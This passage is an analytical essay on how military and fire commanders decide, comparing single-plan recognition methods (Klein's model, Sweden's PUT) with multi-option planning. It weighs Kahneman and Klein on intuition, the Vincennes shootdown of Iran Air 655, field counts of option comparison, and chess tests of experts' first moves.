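Schmitt and Klein propose an alternative, the Recognitional Planning Model, which keeps the war game but drops the requirement for several plans. The commander, with at most five or six trusted advisers, works out what the mission means and forms a rough plan at the same time. This plan is a tentative decision, and subordinate units can begin preparing for it at once.

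The staff then checks whether it has enough transport, supplies and artillery for the plan, and breaks the plan down into tasks. Next it war-games the plan against several enemy courses of action, whereas a staff following the standard process typically tests three plans of its own against the enemy's most likely course of action. If the plan holds up, it is good enough by definition, and the staff completes the order it has been drafting. If the plan fails at any point, the commander repairs or replaces it. When the staff comes across an idea that looks better, the commander can still compare it with a plan that already works.

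Schmitt and Klein argue that working on a single plan makes better use of the most experienced person in the headquarters. In an earlier study of a Marine regimental command post, they and their colleagues found that the commander could produce better options than his staff in a fraction of the time. They also describe four officers in an Army division who wrote a revised order in 35 minutes by working on one plan and correcting it as they went.

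A staff that develops only one plan may see it fail late and have to start again. Schmitt and Klein reply that developing one plan, rejecting it and making another still takes less time than fully developing several. They add that a first plan rarely fails outright, and that they never saw a war game eliminate one. They attribute this to the staff finding serious flaws earlier. It could also be that staffs committed to a plan do not try very hard to defeat it.

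### Trials in Sweden and at Fort Leavenworth

Thunholm built on the Recognitional Planning Model but tried to correct the weaknesses he saw in it. In his method, Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT), officers begin by drawing the situation they want to bring about. They assess the present situation, sketch possible solutions and define what success depends on. They then develop one full plan, simulate it and decide. A quick version leaves out the sketches of different solutions.

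He compared PUT in two experiments with the Swedish Army's standard method. Under that method, officers learned to work out at least two enemy options and three fairly detailed plans of their own, and then to score their plans against a set of criteria. Thunholm (2006), in *The Planning Under Time pressure model*, reports these differences:

| Measure | PUT compared with the standard method |
|---|---|
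| Time to decide | Significantly shorter |
| Plan quality, first experiment | No average difference |
| Plan quality, second experiment | Higher |
| Confidence in the decision | Higher |
| Felt time pressure | Lower |
| Rating for realistic conditions | 5.1 against 2.7 |

The time saved was useful but not enormous. After the first comparison, Thunholm estimated that planning time could be cut by more than 25 per cent. He found that division-level planning groups worked about 20 per cent faster. Their plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation than those of groups using the standard method, which kept too closely to doctrinal templates.

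These results are good evidence that preparing three detailed plans does not necessarily lead to a better decision when time is short. They are weaker evidence against considering alternatives at all, because the full version of PUT includes rough sketches of several. Thunholm was also testing his own method, and he left the number of officers and the rating scale out of his summary. In his 2000 paper, he acknowledged that there was no agreement on what makes a tactical decision good, and one of the six criteria he proposed was how quickly officers reached it.

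The US Army ran a less controlled trial in 2003. Its Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth assembled a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving ones, and trained them in the Recognitional Planning Model for two days. They then used it for five days, first to plan attacks in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea and then to plan a stability mission. Most liked it, and they typically said that they were just doing what they had always done. They estimated that it took at least 30 per cent less time than the MDMP, but this figure is only an impression because no second staff planned the same missions using the MDMP. Klein, Schmitt and Thunholm helped write the manual for the trial and report its results.

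The staff noticed that they tended to rush through mission analysis to get to the plan, as a defender of the longer process might have predicted. They found that the "premortem", in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and look for the reasons, gave them some protection against this. It was optional, but they insisted on it in every round and moved it earlier each time. When new orders forced drastic changes, they revised the plan without showing the usual reluctance to abandon work already done.

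Nobody in the trial asked for a tool to generate or evaluate options. Participants most often asked for tools that would help them picture the battlefield. Similarly, Schmitt and Klein wrote in 1999 that computers could help with detailed planning and writing orders, but that coming up with the plan itself required human creativity.

### The place of intuition in doctrine

The US Army still treats comparing options as the normal way to plan, but it allows two main exceptions. A commander with little time can shorten the MDMP and have the staff develop a single plan, which doctrine in the early 2000s treated as a last resort. Once an operation has begun, commanders can use the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. They use experience and intuition to judge how events have departed from the existing order and to settle on a workable response, which the staff then checks and coordinates.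 This is close to a recognition-primed decision, although it starts from an order that the staff may have produced through the full MDMP.

Training material still focuses heavily on the full process. Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* describes a commercial handbook for staff officers that has 12 pages on developing courses of action, 12 on war-gaming them, and two on planning when time is short.

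Other forces also recognize intuition, but their planning methods still include comparing options. In his memoir *RPD*, Schmitt recounts how the recognition model helped inform US Marine Corps doctrine. Yet the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* has a separate step for comparing courses of action. According to Rolls, Canadian doctrine describes analysis and intuition as complementary, but all the planning methods it provides rely on comparing options.

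Sweden went further, and by 2006 PUT was the only tactical planning model that its National Defence College taught to army and navy officers. Wallin reports in *Rethinking military planning* (2024) that Swedish officers use it mainly at the lower tactical levels, and proposes adapting it for higher headquarters.

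## The case for trusting recognition only where experience can teach it

Planning methods that start from the commander's first idea, such as the one Sweden adopted, depend on that idea being sound. Psychologists who study errors of judgment doubt that commanders can judge its soundness by how sure they feel.

Daniel Kahneman, the best known of these psychologists, formed his doubts about intuitive judgment while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces in the 1950s. After field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well that person would do in training and in combat. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this misplaced confidence the illusion of validity.

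Klein's early experience with fire officers had been almost the opposite of Kahneman's. The two spent several years working out where they disagreed, and found that they disagreed much less than they had expected. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an intuition should be judged by the environment it came from and the person's chance to learn that environment, and that the person's confidence is a poor guide.

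### Why feeling sure proves little

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, which is easy to check by addition, but about half the students tested at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective universities.

A wrong answer comes to mind as quickly and easily as a right one. Kahneman and Klein explain that good and bad intuitions both come from memory, and that people have no inner signal to tell them apart. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Suppose three crews tell a fire commander that a building is empty, but all three are repeating one radio call. The commander may feel confident because the reports agree, even though only one person has looked.

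*Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people rated a statement as truer when they had seen or heard it before, whether or not it was true. People also tend to believe what they are told, even when they are not busy. Most of this research asked people whether they believed something when nothing was at stake, so it is only suggestive evidence about whether officers believe what they hear over the radio.

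### Regular cues and enough practice

Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's later definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation leads the expert to something in memory that supplies the answer. If this is right, an intuition can be skilled only if two conditions are met.

- **The environment has valid cues.** There are stable links between things a person could notice and what happens next, or between those things and the results of possible actions. The person need not be able to name the cues.
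- **The person has had the chance to learn them.** This takes prolonged practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers went through particular cases with them and found a set of cues, several of which were not yet in the medical literature.

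Investors have no reliable cues to future share prices, because if public information predicted a price rise, the price would already have risen. Long-range political forecasters also lack reliable cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts for fifteen years and found that they forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Firefighters lack the practice to judge a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, because they have had no such fires to learn from.

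People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and the hunches kept coming true. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

Klein and Kahneman still differ on how often intuition goes wrong, and they measure expertise differently. Klein's colleagues usually call people experts if their peers rate them highly. Kahneman's colleagues compare professionals with the best available formula, which is a harder test because someone can easily outdo novices and still do worse than the formula. The fireground commanders were experts by the peer standard, but nobody had compared them with a formula.

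Kahneman and Klein also feel differently about formulas, although they agree on most of the facts. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. Kahneman and Klein think formulas do better where cues are weak, because people use those cues less consistently, and where events are highly predictable, because people's attention lapses. But a formula needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions, and large battles provide few of these.

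### Whether war is a learnable environment

House fires are good to learn from because they recur, spread in similar ways in similar buildings, and respond quickly to what an officer does. At the plastics factory, the officer expected whiter smoke within a minute if his water was reaching the fire. Even this quick feedback is incomplete, because an officer never sees how a different action would have turned out.

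Kahneman and Klein count firefighting as a fairly high-validity environment. More surprisingly, they class warfare with poker as highly valid but uncertain, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. They give no evidence that this is true of war. War may well offer valid cues, but generals get far less practice at learning them than poker players do. A poker player can play thousands of hands and learns within minutes who won each one. A general may command in one or two large battles, and the result arrives late and depends a good deal on weather, supply and the enemy's blunders. Poker players also see far more of their opponents' bluffs exposed than generals do.

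Experience teaches some of a commander's judgments better than others. An officer who has moved a battalion in forty exercises has a good idea how long it takes to cross a stream, and finds out the same day if the estimate is wrong. The same goes for how quickly artillery responds or when tired troops start to miss orders. Experience teaches much less about where the enemy will commit its reserve, whether a lull is a retreat or a trap, or how an enemy government will react to a defeat. An officer sees few such cases, and the enemy has good reason to hide or fake the cues.

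James Shanteau's review of expertise, which Kahneman and Klein cite, divides occupations in much the same way. Shanteau found real skill in photo interpreters and test pilots and poor performance in intelligence analysts. Photo interpreters who identify a shape in a photograph as a tank are making a kind of judgment that can be checked many times over, which is often not true of analysts who judge what the tank is there to do.

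Many professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. This is dangerous because neither the expert nor an onlooker can easily see where the skill stops. A colonel who reliably estimates march times may feel just as sure about the enemy's intentions, even without the skill to judge them.

Klein puts more weight on another ability of experts, noticing that a situation is odd. Both authors accept that experts can do this. The captain in the house with the basement fire noticed that the fire didn't match his expectations, which is different from noticing a fault in his own reasoning. If a situation seems to fit, this ability won't alert an expert to such a fault.

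### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The disaster led the Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress. This case of mistaken recognition is unusually well documented because the ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare those recordings with what the crew remembered, and they reported their findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

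The *Vincennes* was already firing at Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew had reason to expect an attack from there. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the field, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April.

Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which equipment on the aircraft answers with a code. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator on the *Vincennes* saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner never sent it. The operator had pointed his query at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on towards the ship. The investigators think he probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, carried out to sea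 by unusual atmospheric conditions.

He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. From then on, the crew's reports increasingly differed from the data the ship recorded.

| | What crew members reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code used by F-14s | Only a code that civil aircraft also send |
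| Height in the last half-minute | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | Increasing, to 445 knots | Steady, at about 385 knots |
| Course | Turning to attack | Steady, at about 210 degrees |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he fired. An officer who saw it climbing told him it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out, whenever the internal circuit was free, that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

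In the terms of the recognition model, the crew had matched the aircraft to a fighter joining a sea battle. They would expect an attacker to ignore warnings, and the aircraft did not respond to theirs, probably because the pilot was busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers and was not listening to the distress channel. They would also expect an attacker to descend, so the aircraft's steady climb should have violated their expectations, as the quiet in the burning house violated the fire captain's. But the fire captain felt the heat himself, whereas Rogers depended on other people to tell him the aircraft's altitude because his large display could not show it.

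The investigators consulted Navy medical specialists, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was so sure the aircraft was an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. This explanation is the most relevant to recognition, but the investigators could not establish it. They also thought he might have confused height and range on his screen, or called out ranges that others took for heights. Three other men supported his report of a descent, but it is not clear that they reached that view independently.

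On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, crew members read the airliner's civil code and saw it climbing. Two remembered taking it for a flight carrying pilgrims, and an officer judged it no threat. But the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading toward it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably still have fired. He told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent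 might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the combat system's data. If Crowe was right, the main fault lay in a rule that presumed hostility, and better recognition could have done little to help. Crist accepted part of that point, since he ordered a correction to guidance that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

Neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions was well met. Many cues were weak because an attacker could imitate an airliner by using a civil code or flying in a civil air corridor. Such corridors covered more than half the Gulf. Height was a better cue, and the investigators called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. More than 1,000 commercial flights flew over the Gulf each week, so a crew could in principle have learned what an airliner's climb looks like.

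The *Vincennes* crew had little such practice. The ship had never been in combat, and it missed some of the usual exercises because it deployed early. In May it had practised against 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic near the Philippines, but the crew told friend from enemy mainly by a secure military code. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would send that code, so the exercise taught the crew little about telling the two apart. Fogarty considered the ship adequately trained, but he recommended that future exercises include target drones flying like airliners.

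The early feedback was also wrong. The ship reported that it had shot down an F-14, and its headquarters confirmed the kill within minutes. The headquarters didn't report that an airliner was overdue at Dubai until more than seven hours later. If the ship had shot down a small private aircraft that nobody missed, the crew might have learned from the episode as if it were a success.

The recordings also raise a problem for interview research. One man remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It was at that height, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Another said he could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. The researchers who interviewed fire officers had no recordings to help them catch such mistakes.

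### Recognising first, then criticising

Researchers sympathetic to the recognition view replied that experts can check their first reading of a situation. In 1996 Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf proposed the Recognition/Metacognition model, in which an expert recognises a situation and then, if circumstances allow, looks for errors in that reading.

The expert begins with a quick test: whether there is time before acting, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether anything about the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful. If any answer is no, the expert acts at once, as in the simplest form of the recognition-primed model. If all are yes, the expert checks the story that explains the evidence for gaps, conflicting evidence and assumptions that may be false. To repair a fault, the expert can collect more information, search memory or change an assumption. The expert then repeats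 the quick test, and stops when the story is good enough or time has run out.

On the *Vincennes*, the quick test would have favoured a check. When the ship announced a hostile F-14, the aircraft was 28 miles away and closing at five or six miles a minute, which left about three minutes. The military code had appeared only briefly, and the aircraft was climbing, sending a civil code and flying inside a civil corridor. The quickest check would have taken seconds. Crist noted that Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct height on the console in front of him but did not look.

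A critic can also explain such conflicts away. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use a civil code as camouflage or choose a corridor to confuse its target, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still come down and attack. These are all possible, but each adds an assumption, and the model's safeguard is that an expert who needs too many of them should drop the story and try another. A late airliner whose pilot was not listening explains the recorded facts with far fewer assumptions.

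Cohen, Freeman and their colleagues taught these steps to US naval officers and tested them on tactical scenarios. Trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with their first assessment and thought of more alternative explanations. This is good evidence that officers can learn the habit, but weaker evidence that they will decide better in a real fight, because the course had taught them to do much of what the tests measured. Some support comes from a very different setting, where Allred and colleagues report that people spot false headlines better when they deliberate.

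For plans made over hours, Kahneman and Klein both favour Klein's premortem, the exercise that the Fort Leavenworth staff insisted on keeping. Team members imagine that the plan has failed, spend two minutes writing down reasons why, and read them out in turn, starting with the leader. This gives people who have doubts a reason to voice them before the group commits. The officer who suggested a commercial flight did speak up, but no one was required to follow up the suggestion.

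Finding the faults in an option draws on experience, just as recognition does. The lieutenant at the overpass found the faults in the harness, which he was considering for its usual purpose, but missed the one in the ladder belt, which he was using in a new way.

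## How often military commanders compare options

In the 1985 interviews, fireground officers compared options at about one decision point in ten. Over the next decade, researchers made similar counts for people whose work is closer to commanding troops or ships. The share of decisions in which these people compared options ranged from one in 27 to almost half.

### Four counts after 1985

Klein co-wrote three of the four studies. *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command* (Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) describes student officers at Fort Knox who were learning to lead a platoon of four tanks. One researcher rode in the student's tank and interviewed him about twenty minutes after the exercise. *A Knowledge Elicitation Study of Military Planning* (Thordsen, Galushka and colleagues, 1990) covers three planning exercises by Army staffs. The researchers observed all three and taped the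 most realistic one, a five-hour session at Fort Hood. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports on the commanders of a large forest-fire operation. Two observers lived with them for eight days.

The fourth study dealt with Aegis cruisers, the type of ship that shot down the Iranian airliner. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel and collected accounts of 14 incidents in the fleet.

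| People | Method | Decisions | By recognition | By comparing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student tank platoon leaders | Observation, then interview | 55 | 42% | 33% |
| Army brigade staff | Observation and tapes | 27 | Most | One decision (4%) |
| 17 wildland fire commanders | Observation, and interviews up to five months later | 110 | 51% | 45% |
| 31 Aegis personnel | Interviews about past incidents | 183, of which 103 concerned the situation | 95% of actions | 5% of actions |

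In the remaining tank and wildland decisions, people compared explanations of what was happening but not actions. These made up 26 per cent of the students' decisions and about 5 per cent of the fire commanders'.

In his 1997 review for the Army, Klein summarised such studies by saying that recognition accounts for 50 to 95 per cent of experienced people's decisions and that comparing options "rarely occurs". He listed tank platoon leaders, design engineers, urban and wildland firefighters and brigade planners. The wildland fire commanders, at the bottom of his range, compared actions 45 per cent of the time, which is not rare. The tank platoon leaders fall below the range, and they were not experienced. Klein had written in 1989 that he watched some design engineers at the Defense Department list their options for displays and controls and weigh them systematically, which he thought made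 sense.

The share also depends on how many easy decisions the researcher counts. In the 1989 article, Klein put recognition at 50 to 80 per cent of experienced people's decisions in non-routine incidents, but at more than 90 per cent once he included routine ones. If a commander makes ten hard decisions in a day and compares options in four of them, the share is 40 per cent. If the researcher adds 90 routine orders that the commander gave without comparing options, the share drops to 4 per cent, although the commander handled the hard decisions in the same way.

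Other research teams provide some independent support. Klein's review cites experiments with airline crews handling simulated emergencies, Navy electronic warfare technicians, and experienced British Army officers. Pascual and Henderson of Britain's Defence Research Agency studied the officers in simulated exercises, and their work is the most relevant to command on land. Klein says all these studies agree with the recognition model, but he does not give the proportion of decisions in which anyone compared options.

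The Fort Hood staff compared options only once, although doctrine told staffs to compare them, which makes this result look like the strongest evidence from the Army. But the staff also never asked its intelligence officer for information about what the enemy was doing, so the officers may have skipped comparisons because they were skilled or because they were planning carelessly. Fallesen's *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research*, a review for the Army's research institute, treats failures to generate and evaluate alternatives as shortcomings in planning. Different reports can therefore describe the same behaviour as expertise or as a fault, and counting how often officers compare options cannot show which description is right.

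### Choosing from a list on an Aegis cruiser

Someone has to decide what an approaching aircraft is before an Aegis officer can decide what to do about it. More than half of the decisions that Kaempf and colleagues identified were of the first kind. Drawing on the same research, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers used feature matching in 87 per cent of the exchanges about the situation. This means they compared what they observed with something they had met before. For example, an aircraft's speed, height and course might together look like a patrol plane's. In 12 per cent of the exchanges, officers built a story to explain the evidence.

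When choosing actions, officers recognised a tactic that applied under the rules of engagement 94 per cent of the time. In the other 6 per cent of cases, they worked out a general approach from past experience. Kaempf and colleagues report similar figures of 95 and 5 per cent, but their 5 per cent refers to comparisons between options, and extending past experience to a new case does not require a second option. If all 80 decisions that did not concern the situation were about actions, officers compared options in only four of them.

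Unlike the fireground commanders, these officers had the advantage of battle orders and rules of engagement, which set out beforehand much of what a ship should do about a possible attacker, such as when to issue a warning, light up the aircraft with radar or launch decoys. The people who wrote those orders had time to consider alternatives. An officer who identifies the aircraft and then follows the orders has not compared options, but the organisation may have done so months earlier. The Aegis figures are therefore good evidence that officers under pressure do not stop to weigh tactics against each other, but weaker evidence that an officer's own experience supplies the action, as the recognition model claims.

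The Navy also had evidence that did not depend on memory. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, recorded ten teams in a simulator of a cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and operates the ship in combat. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf and deliberately ambiguous. The recordings were unusually informative because the Navy trains crews to report every action aloud. The captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight, often thought aloud as well.

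According to Morrison and colleagues, the talk in tests like these also consisted mainly of feature matching, and officers then typically selected from preplanned responses that seemed to fit. This supports the interviews only in general terms, because they don't report how many comparisons officers made, and an officer who selects from several responses may well be comparing them.

A low rate of comparison may mean that the first option was obviously right, or that nobody thought of a better one. A captain who is unsure about an approaching aircraft can turn the ship and see whether the aircraft turns to follow, but only one team in the simulator sessions did this. Hutchins and Kowalski thought it would have been very effective, though they saw no fair way to mark the other teams down for leaving it out. Most teams also failed to use several other ways of testing an aircraft's intentions,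 such as firing a flare to get the pilot's attention.

Officers can be just as slow to think of a second explanation. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that people tend to form only a few hypotheses from early information and find it hard to add others, even when later information contradicts the ones they have. They also cite an experiment that found several biases in naval personnel trained and experienced in air defence, including a tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Klein claims in a 1997 review that experienced people do not show the biases found in restricted laboratory experiments. The naval experiment is a serious counterexample because it tested experienced people on their normal kind of work.

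### Commanders with more time

The forest fires burned for a month, covered more than 25,000 acres and required about 4,000 people. The commanders in the study had a median of 24 years' firefighting experience. Some directed crews near the flames, while others handled planning, supplies or finance, or divided scarce crews among several fires. Their median decision took between five minutes and an hour, but they made nearly a third in under 30 seconds. These commanders compared options more often than city fire officers did. Taynor and colleagues had predicted this because the forest fire commanders had more time and had to coordinate with more people.

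One commander used both methods during a single escape. He had 80 people digging a fire line between steep ridges when observers reported smoke below them, and he ordered everyone down to a creek. Once they had rested, he told them to clear the brush around the creek bed. This would make room for their fire shelters, small tents that can protect a person while a fire passes over, and would keep them too busy to become alarmed. He said he had not deliberated about this order at all.

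He then had to decide whether to stay there. The cliff above them had nothing on it to burn, so it protected them on one side, but burning logs could roll off the top. A scout found a more open place with more gravel further downstream. The commander weighed the two places for several minutes, then moved his crews. Once they were safe, he compared two difficult routes back to camp, one further down the creek and the other up a steep ridge.

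He was as experienced when he compared the two places as when he gave the order about the brush, but now he had two possible actions with different dangers and a few minutes to think. This is consistent with the recognition model, since Klein never claimed that experts always avoid comparison. But it does not fit the idea that people compare options mainly because they lack experience.

Taynor and colleagues nevertheless attributed a second pattern mainly to experience. Commanders compared actions in 38 per cent of the 79 decisions within their own job, such as where to put a fire line, and in 61 per cent of the 31 organisational decisions, which depended on how other people would react. The researchers argue that these men had come up through firefighting and so had more practice at fighting fires than at negotiating.

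Organisational problems also tend to involve more people to satisfy. When the area commander divided the region's fires among his teams, he knew that the division would affect each fire's national priority, and therefore his chances of getting more crews. Another commander heard one of his people give an unlikely description of the fire over a busy radio network. He saw at once that the report was wrong and could do harm, but he weighed different ways of correcting the person because the choice would affect his own people and others. Anyone, however experienced, might need to compare options in such cases. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of less practice from the effect of having more people to satisfy. The difference between 38 and 61 per cent is also less certain than its significance test suggests (*p* = 0.027), because the test treats the decisions as independent although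 they all came from 17 men.

These results do not fit well with a claim in Klein's 1989 article. He wrote that he would expect teams to compare options more often, because they have to justify decisions and settle conflicts, but that his studies, such as the one of the Fort Hood staff, had not found this. But the wildland commanders also worked in teams, and they compared actions far more often than the city fire officers, who mostly decided alone.

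### What the researchers count

The city fire officers decided by recognition at 81 per cent of their decision points and the wildland commanders at 51 per cent. Taynor and colleagues warn that some of that gap comes from a change in coding. In the wildland study, a decision counted as recognition only if the commander had compared neither explanations of the situation nor actions. The 1985 researchers, who studied the city officers, did not distinguish between these two kinds of comparison, so they would also have counted a decision in which an officer compared two explanations and then knew at once what to do.

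In their table, only five of the 110 wildland decisions were of that mixed kind. Counting them as recognition would have raised the share from 51 to about 55 per cent, still far below 81, so most of the gap must have another cause.

A different coding rule matters much more. Many commanders used more than one method on the same decision. They might consider one action on its own, for example, and then compare it with another. Taynor and colleagues counted any decision that included a comparison as a comparison. Under that rule, commanders compared explanations or actions in 54 of the 110 decisions (49 per cent). In 41 of those 54, the commander also used a method that the researchers class as recognition. Only 13 decisions (12 per cent) involved comparison alone.

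The 49 per cent figure is the relevant one for whether experts ever weigh alternatives, and the 12 per cent figure for how often they rely on comparison alone. A decision counted as a comparison even if the commander compared only two actions on one aspect, such as cost, so very few of the 54 decisions may have resembled the Army's decision matrix.

The tank study used a simpler rule. The researchers put each decision in one category according to what the student had mainly done, even though a student could have compared both explanations and actions. They also counted waiting for the right moment as recognition, as when a student watched for the enemy to reach a certain point before asking permission to withdraw. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the tank and wildland percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

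### How far to trust the interviews

The interviews in the wildland study took place at different times, which allows a partial test of how far memory distorts such accounts. The researchers asked about five decisions as the commanders made them, another 45 within two days, and the remaining 60 three or five months later.

The share of snap decisions, in which the commander recognised the situation at once and acted automatically, fell from 38 per cent in the earlier interviews to 23 per cent in the later ones. Decisions described in the later interviews also tended to have taken longer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Taynor and colleagues combined all the interviews. Yet the drop in snap decisions is too large to dismiss in such a small sample. It suggests that delay makes people seem more deliberate, either because they add reasons afterwards or because they remember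 the decisions they agonised over. If so, studies that rely on old memories may underestimate how often commanders rely on recognition, which would favour Klein's view.

Recordings capture only what people say aloud, so they miss silent comparisons. They can also overstate how often commanders compare options, because a subordinate may propose an alternative that the commander never seriously considers. The interviews and recordings on Aegis ships agree, which is reassuring because the two methods have partly different weaknesses, but neither can detect a comparison that someone makes silently and without noticing.

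Who coded the decisions also matters. In the wildland study, Klein's colleagues developed the categories, carried out the interviews and classified the answers. Klein later co-wrote a journal article on naval command, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996). The wildland researchers had two people independently code a sample of 18 decisions, a useful precaution that the 1985 team had not taken. The two coders agreed exactly on how the commander had chosen the action in 94 per cent of cases, and agreed on whether he had recognised the situation in 89 per cent. This is good evidence that the coders were not simply sorting decisions at random or to suit themselves, but it does not show that a sceptic would have defined the categories in the same way.

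These researchers reported that wildland commanders compared actions 45 per cent of the time and that student tank commanders mostly did not decide by recognition. Such results somewhat weaken the suspicion that the researchers found only what they wanted. Klein's 1997 review, like the 1985 study, treats interview data as a source of hypotheses. On that view, the interviews can show that experts often act without consciously comparing options, but a precise figure such as 95 per cent deserves much less confidence.

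### Where "rarely" is right

The evidence that experts rarely compare options is strongest when they face a familiar kind of problem and have to act within a minute or two, as the city fire officers and Aegis crews did. Taynor and colleagues also mention a second study of city fire commanders, from 1987, in which officers compared options at less than 12.5 per cent of decision points. The less experienced commanders in that study deliberated more about what to do. Klein reports that experienced commanders spend more of their deliberation on working out what is happening.

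People are more likely to compare options when a problem is unfamiliar, as the fire at the pumping station suggested and the tank students seem to confirm. The students noticed much the same things as their instructors, but they mentioned what the enemy might do only 67 times, compared with the instructors' 107. Comparing options did not make up for this, because a student could weigh two routes carefully without asking how the enemy would respond to either.

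More time also gives people more opportunity to compare options, but a long planning session may still leave little time for each decision. The Fort Hood staff made 27 decisions in five hours, and Klein estimates that about 20 of them took less than a minute each. For a staff to compare options properly, someone has to pick out the few decisions that deserve it.

Rank alone is a poor guide to how often commanders compare options. The brigade staff almost never did, while fire commanders responsible for thousands of people often did. Klein lists the need to justify a choice and the need to settle a conflict as conditions that favour comparison, and these probably matter more than seniority. Both become more common as a commander has to satisfy more people, so comparison may well be more frequent in higher headquarters. None of the four counts covers a general choosing between campaign plans,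 and all of them date from before the mid-1990s.

The claim is also weakest when every option is bad. A commander who evaluates options one at a time stops at the first that is good enough. If none is, the commander has to compare them to find the least bad. Klein argues that the hardest choices usually matter least, because two options are difficult to separate only when they are about equally good. That is true of two equally tiring routes back to camp, but not of options that seem equal only because nobody can tell how they will turn out. The commander at the creek might have been unable to tell whether the cliff or the gravel was safer, and one of them could still have killed his crew. Waiting for a clearly acceptable option would also have been dangerous, because the fire was still moving.

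## How good an expert's first option is

A commander who seldom compares options depends on the first one that comes to mind. At a fire, it is hard to tell how often that option is good, because nobody can go back and try the orders the officer didn't give. Researchers have therefore done much of their testing in chess, where grandmasters or a computer can grade every possible move.

### First moves in chess

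Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok tested the claim in 1995 with 16 skilled chess players. Each player studied four difficult positions and thought aloud while looking for a good move. The researchers noted the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player kept it. Afterwards the players rated every legal move, and they rated most of them poor but their own first moves good.

People may rate a move highly because they thought of it themselves, so the researchers also used an outside standard. The positions came from games in which panels of grandmasters had given points to the moves they considered playable. Klein reports the result in his 1997 review for the Army.

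| | Moves with points | Moves without points | Share with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moves the players mentioned | 41 | 23 | 64% |
| All legal moves | 20 | 104 | 16% |

The players' first ideas were about four times as likely to be playable as a legal move picked at random. This is good evidence that experience brings reasonable options to mind early. But random choice is a low standard, since no regular player would consider most of the legal moves in a chess position. A harder test would compare the first ideas with the same players' later ideas, or with the moves they finally chose.

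More than a third of the first moves earned no points. This is consistent with the recognition model, in which the commander imagines an action before ordering it and so has a chance to catch a bad one. The check therefore matters a good deal, and a commander too rushed to make it would be relying on a first option that fails fairly often.

### Handball and "take the first"

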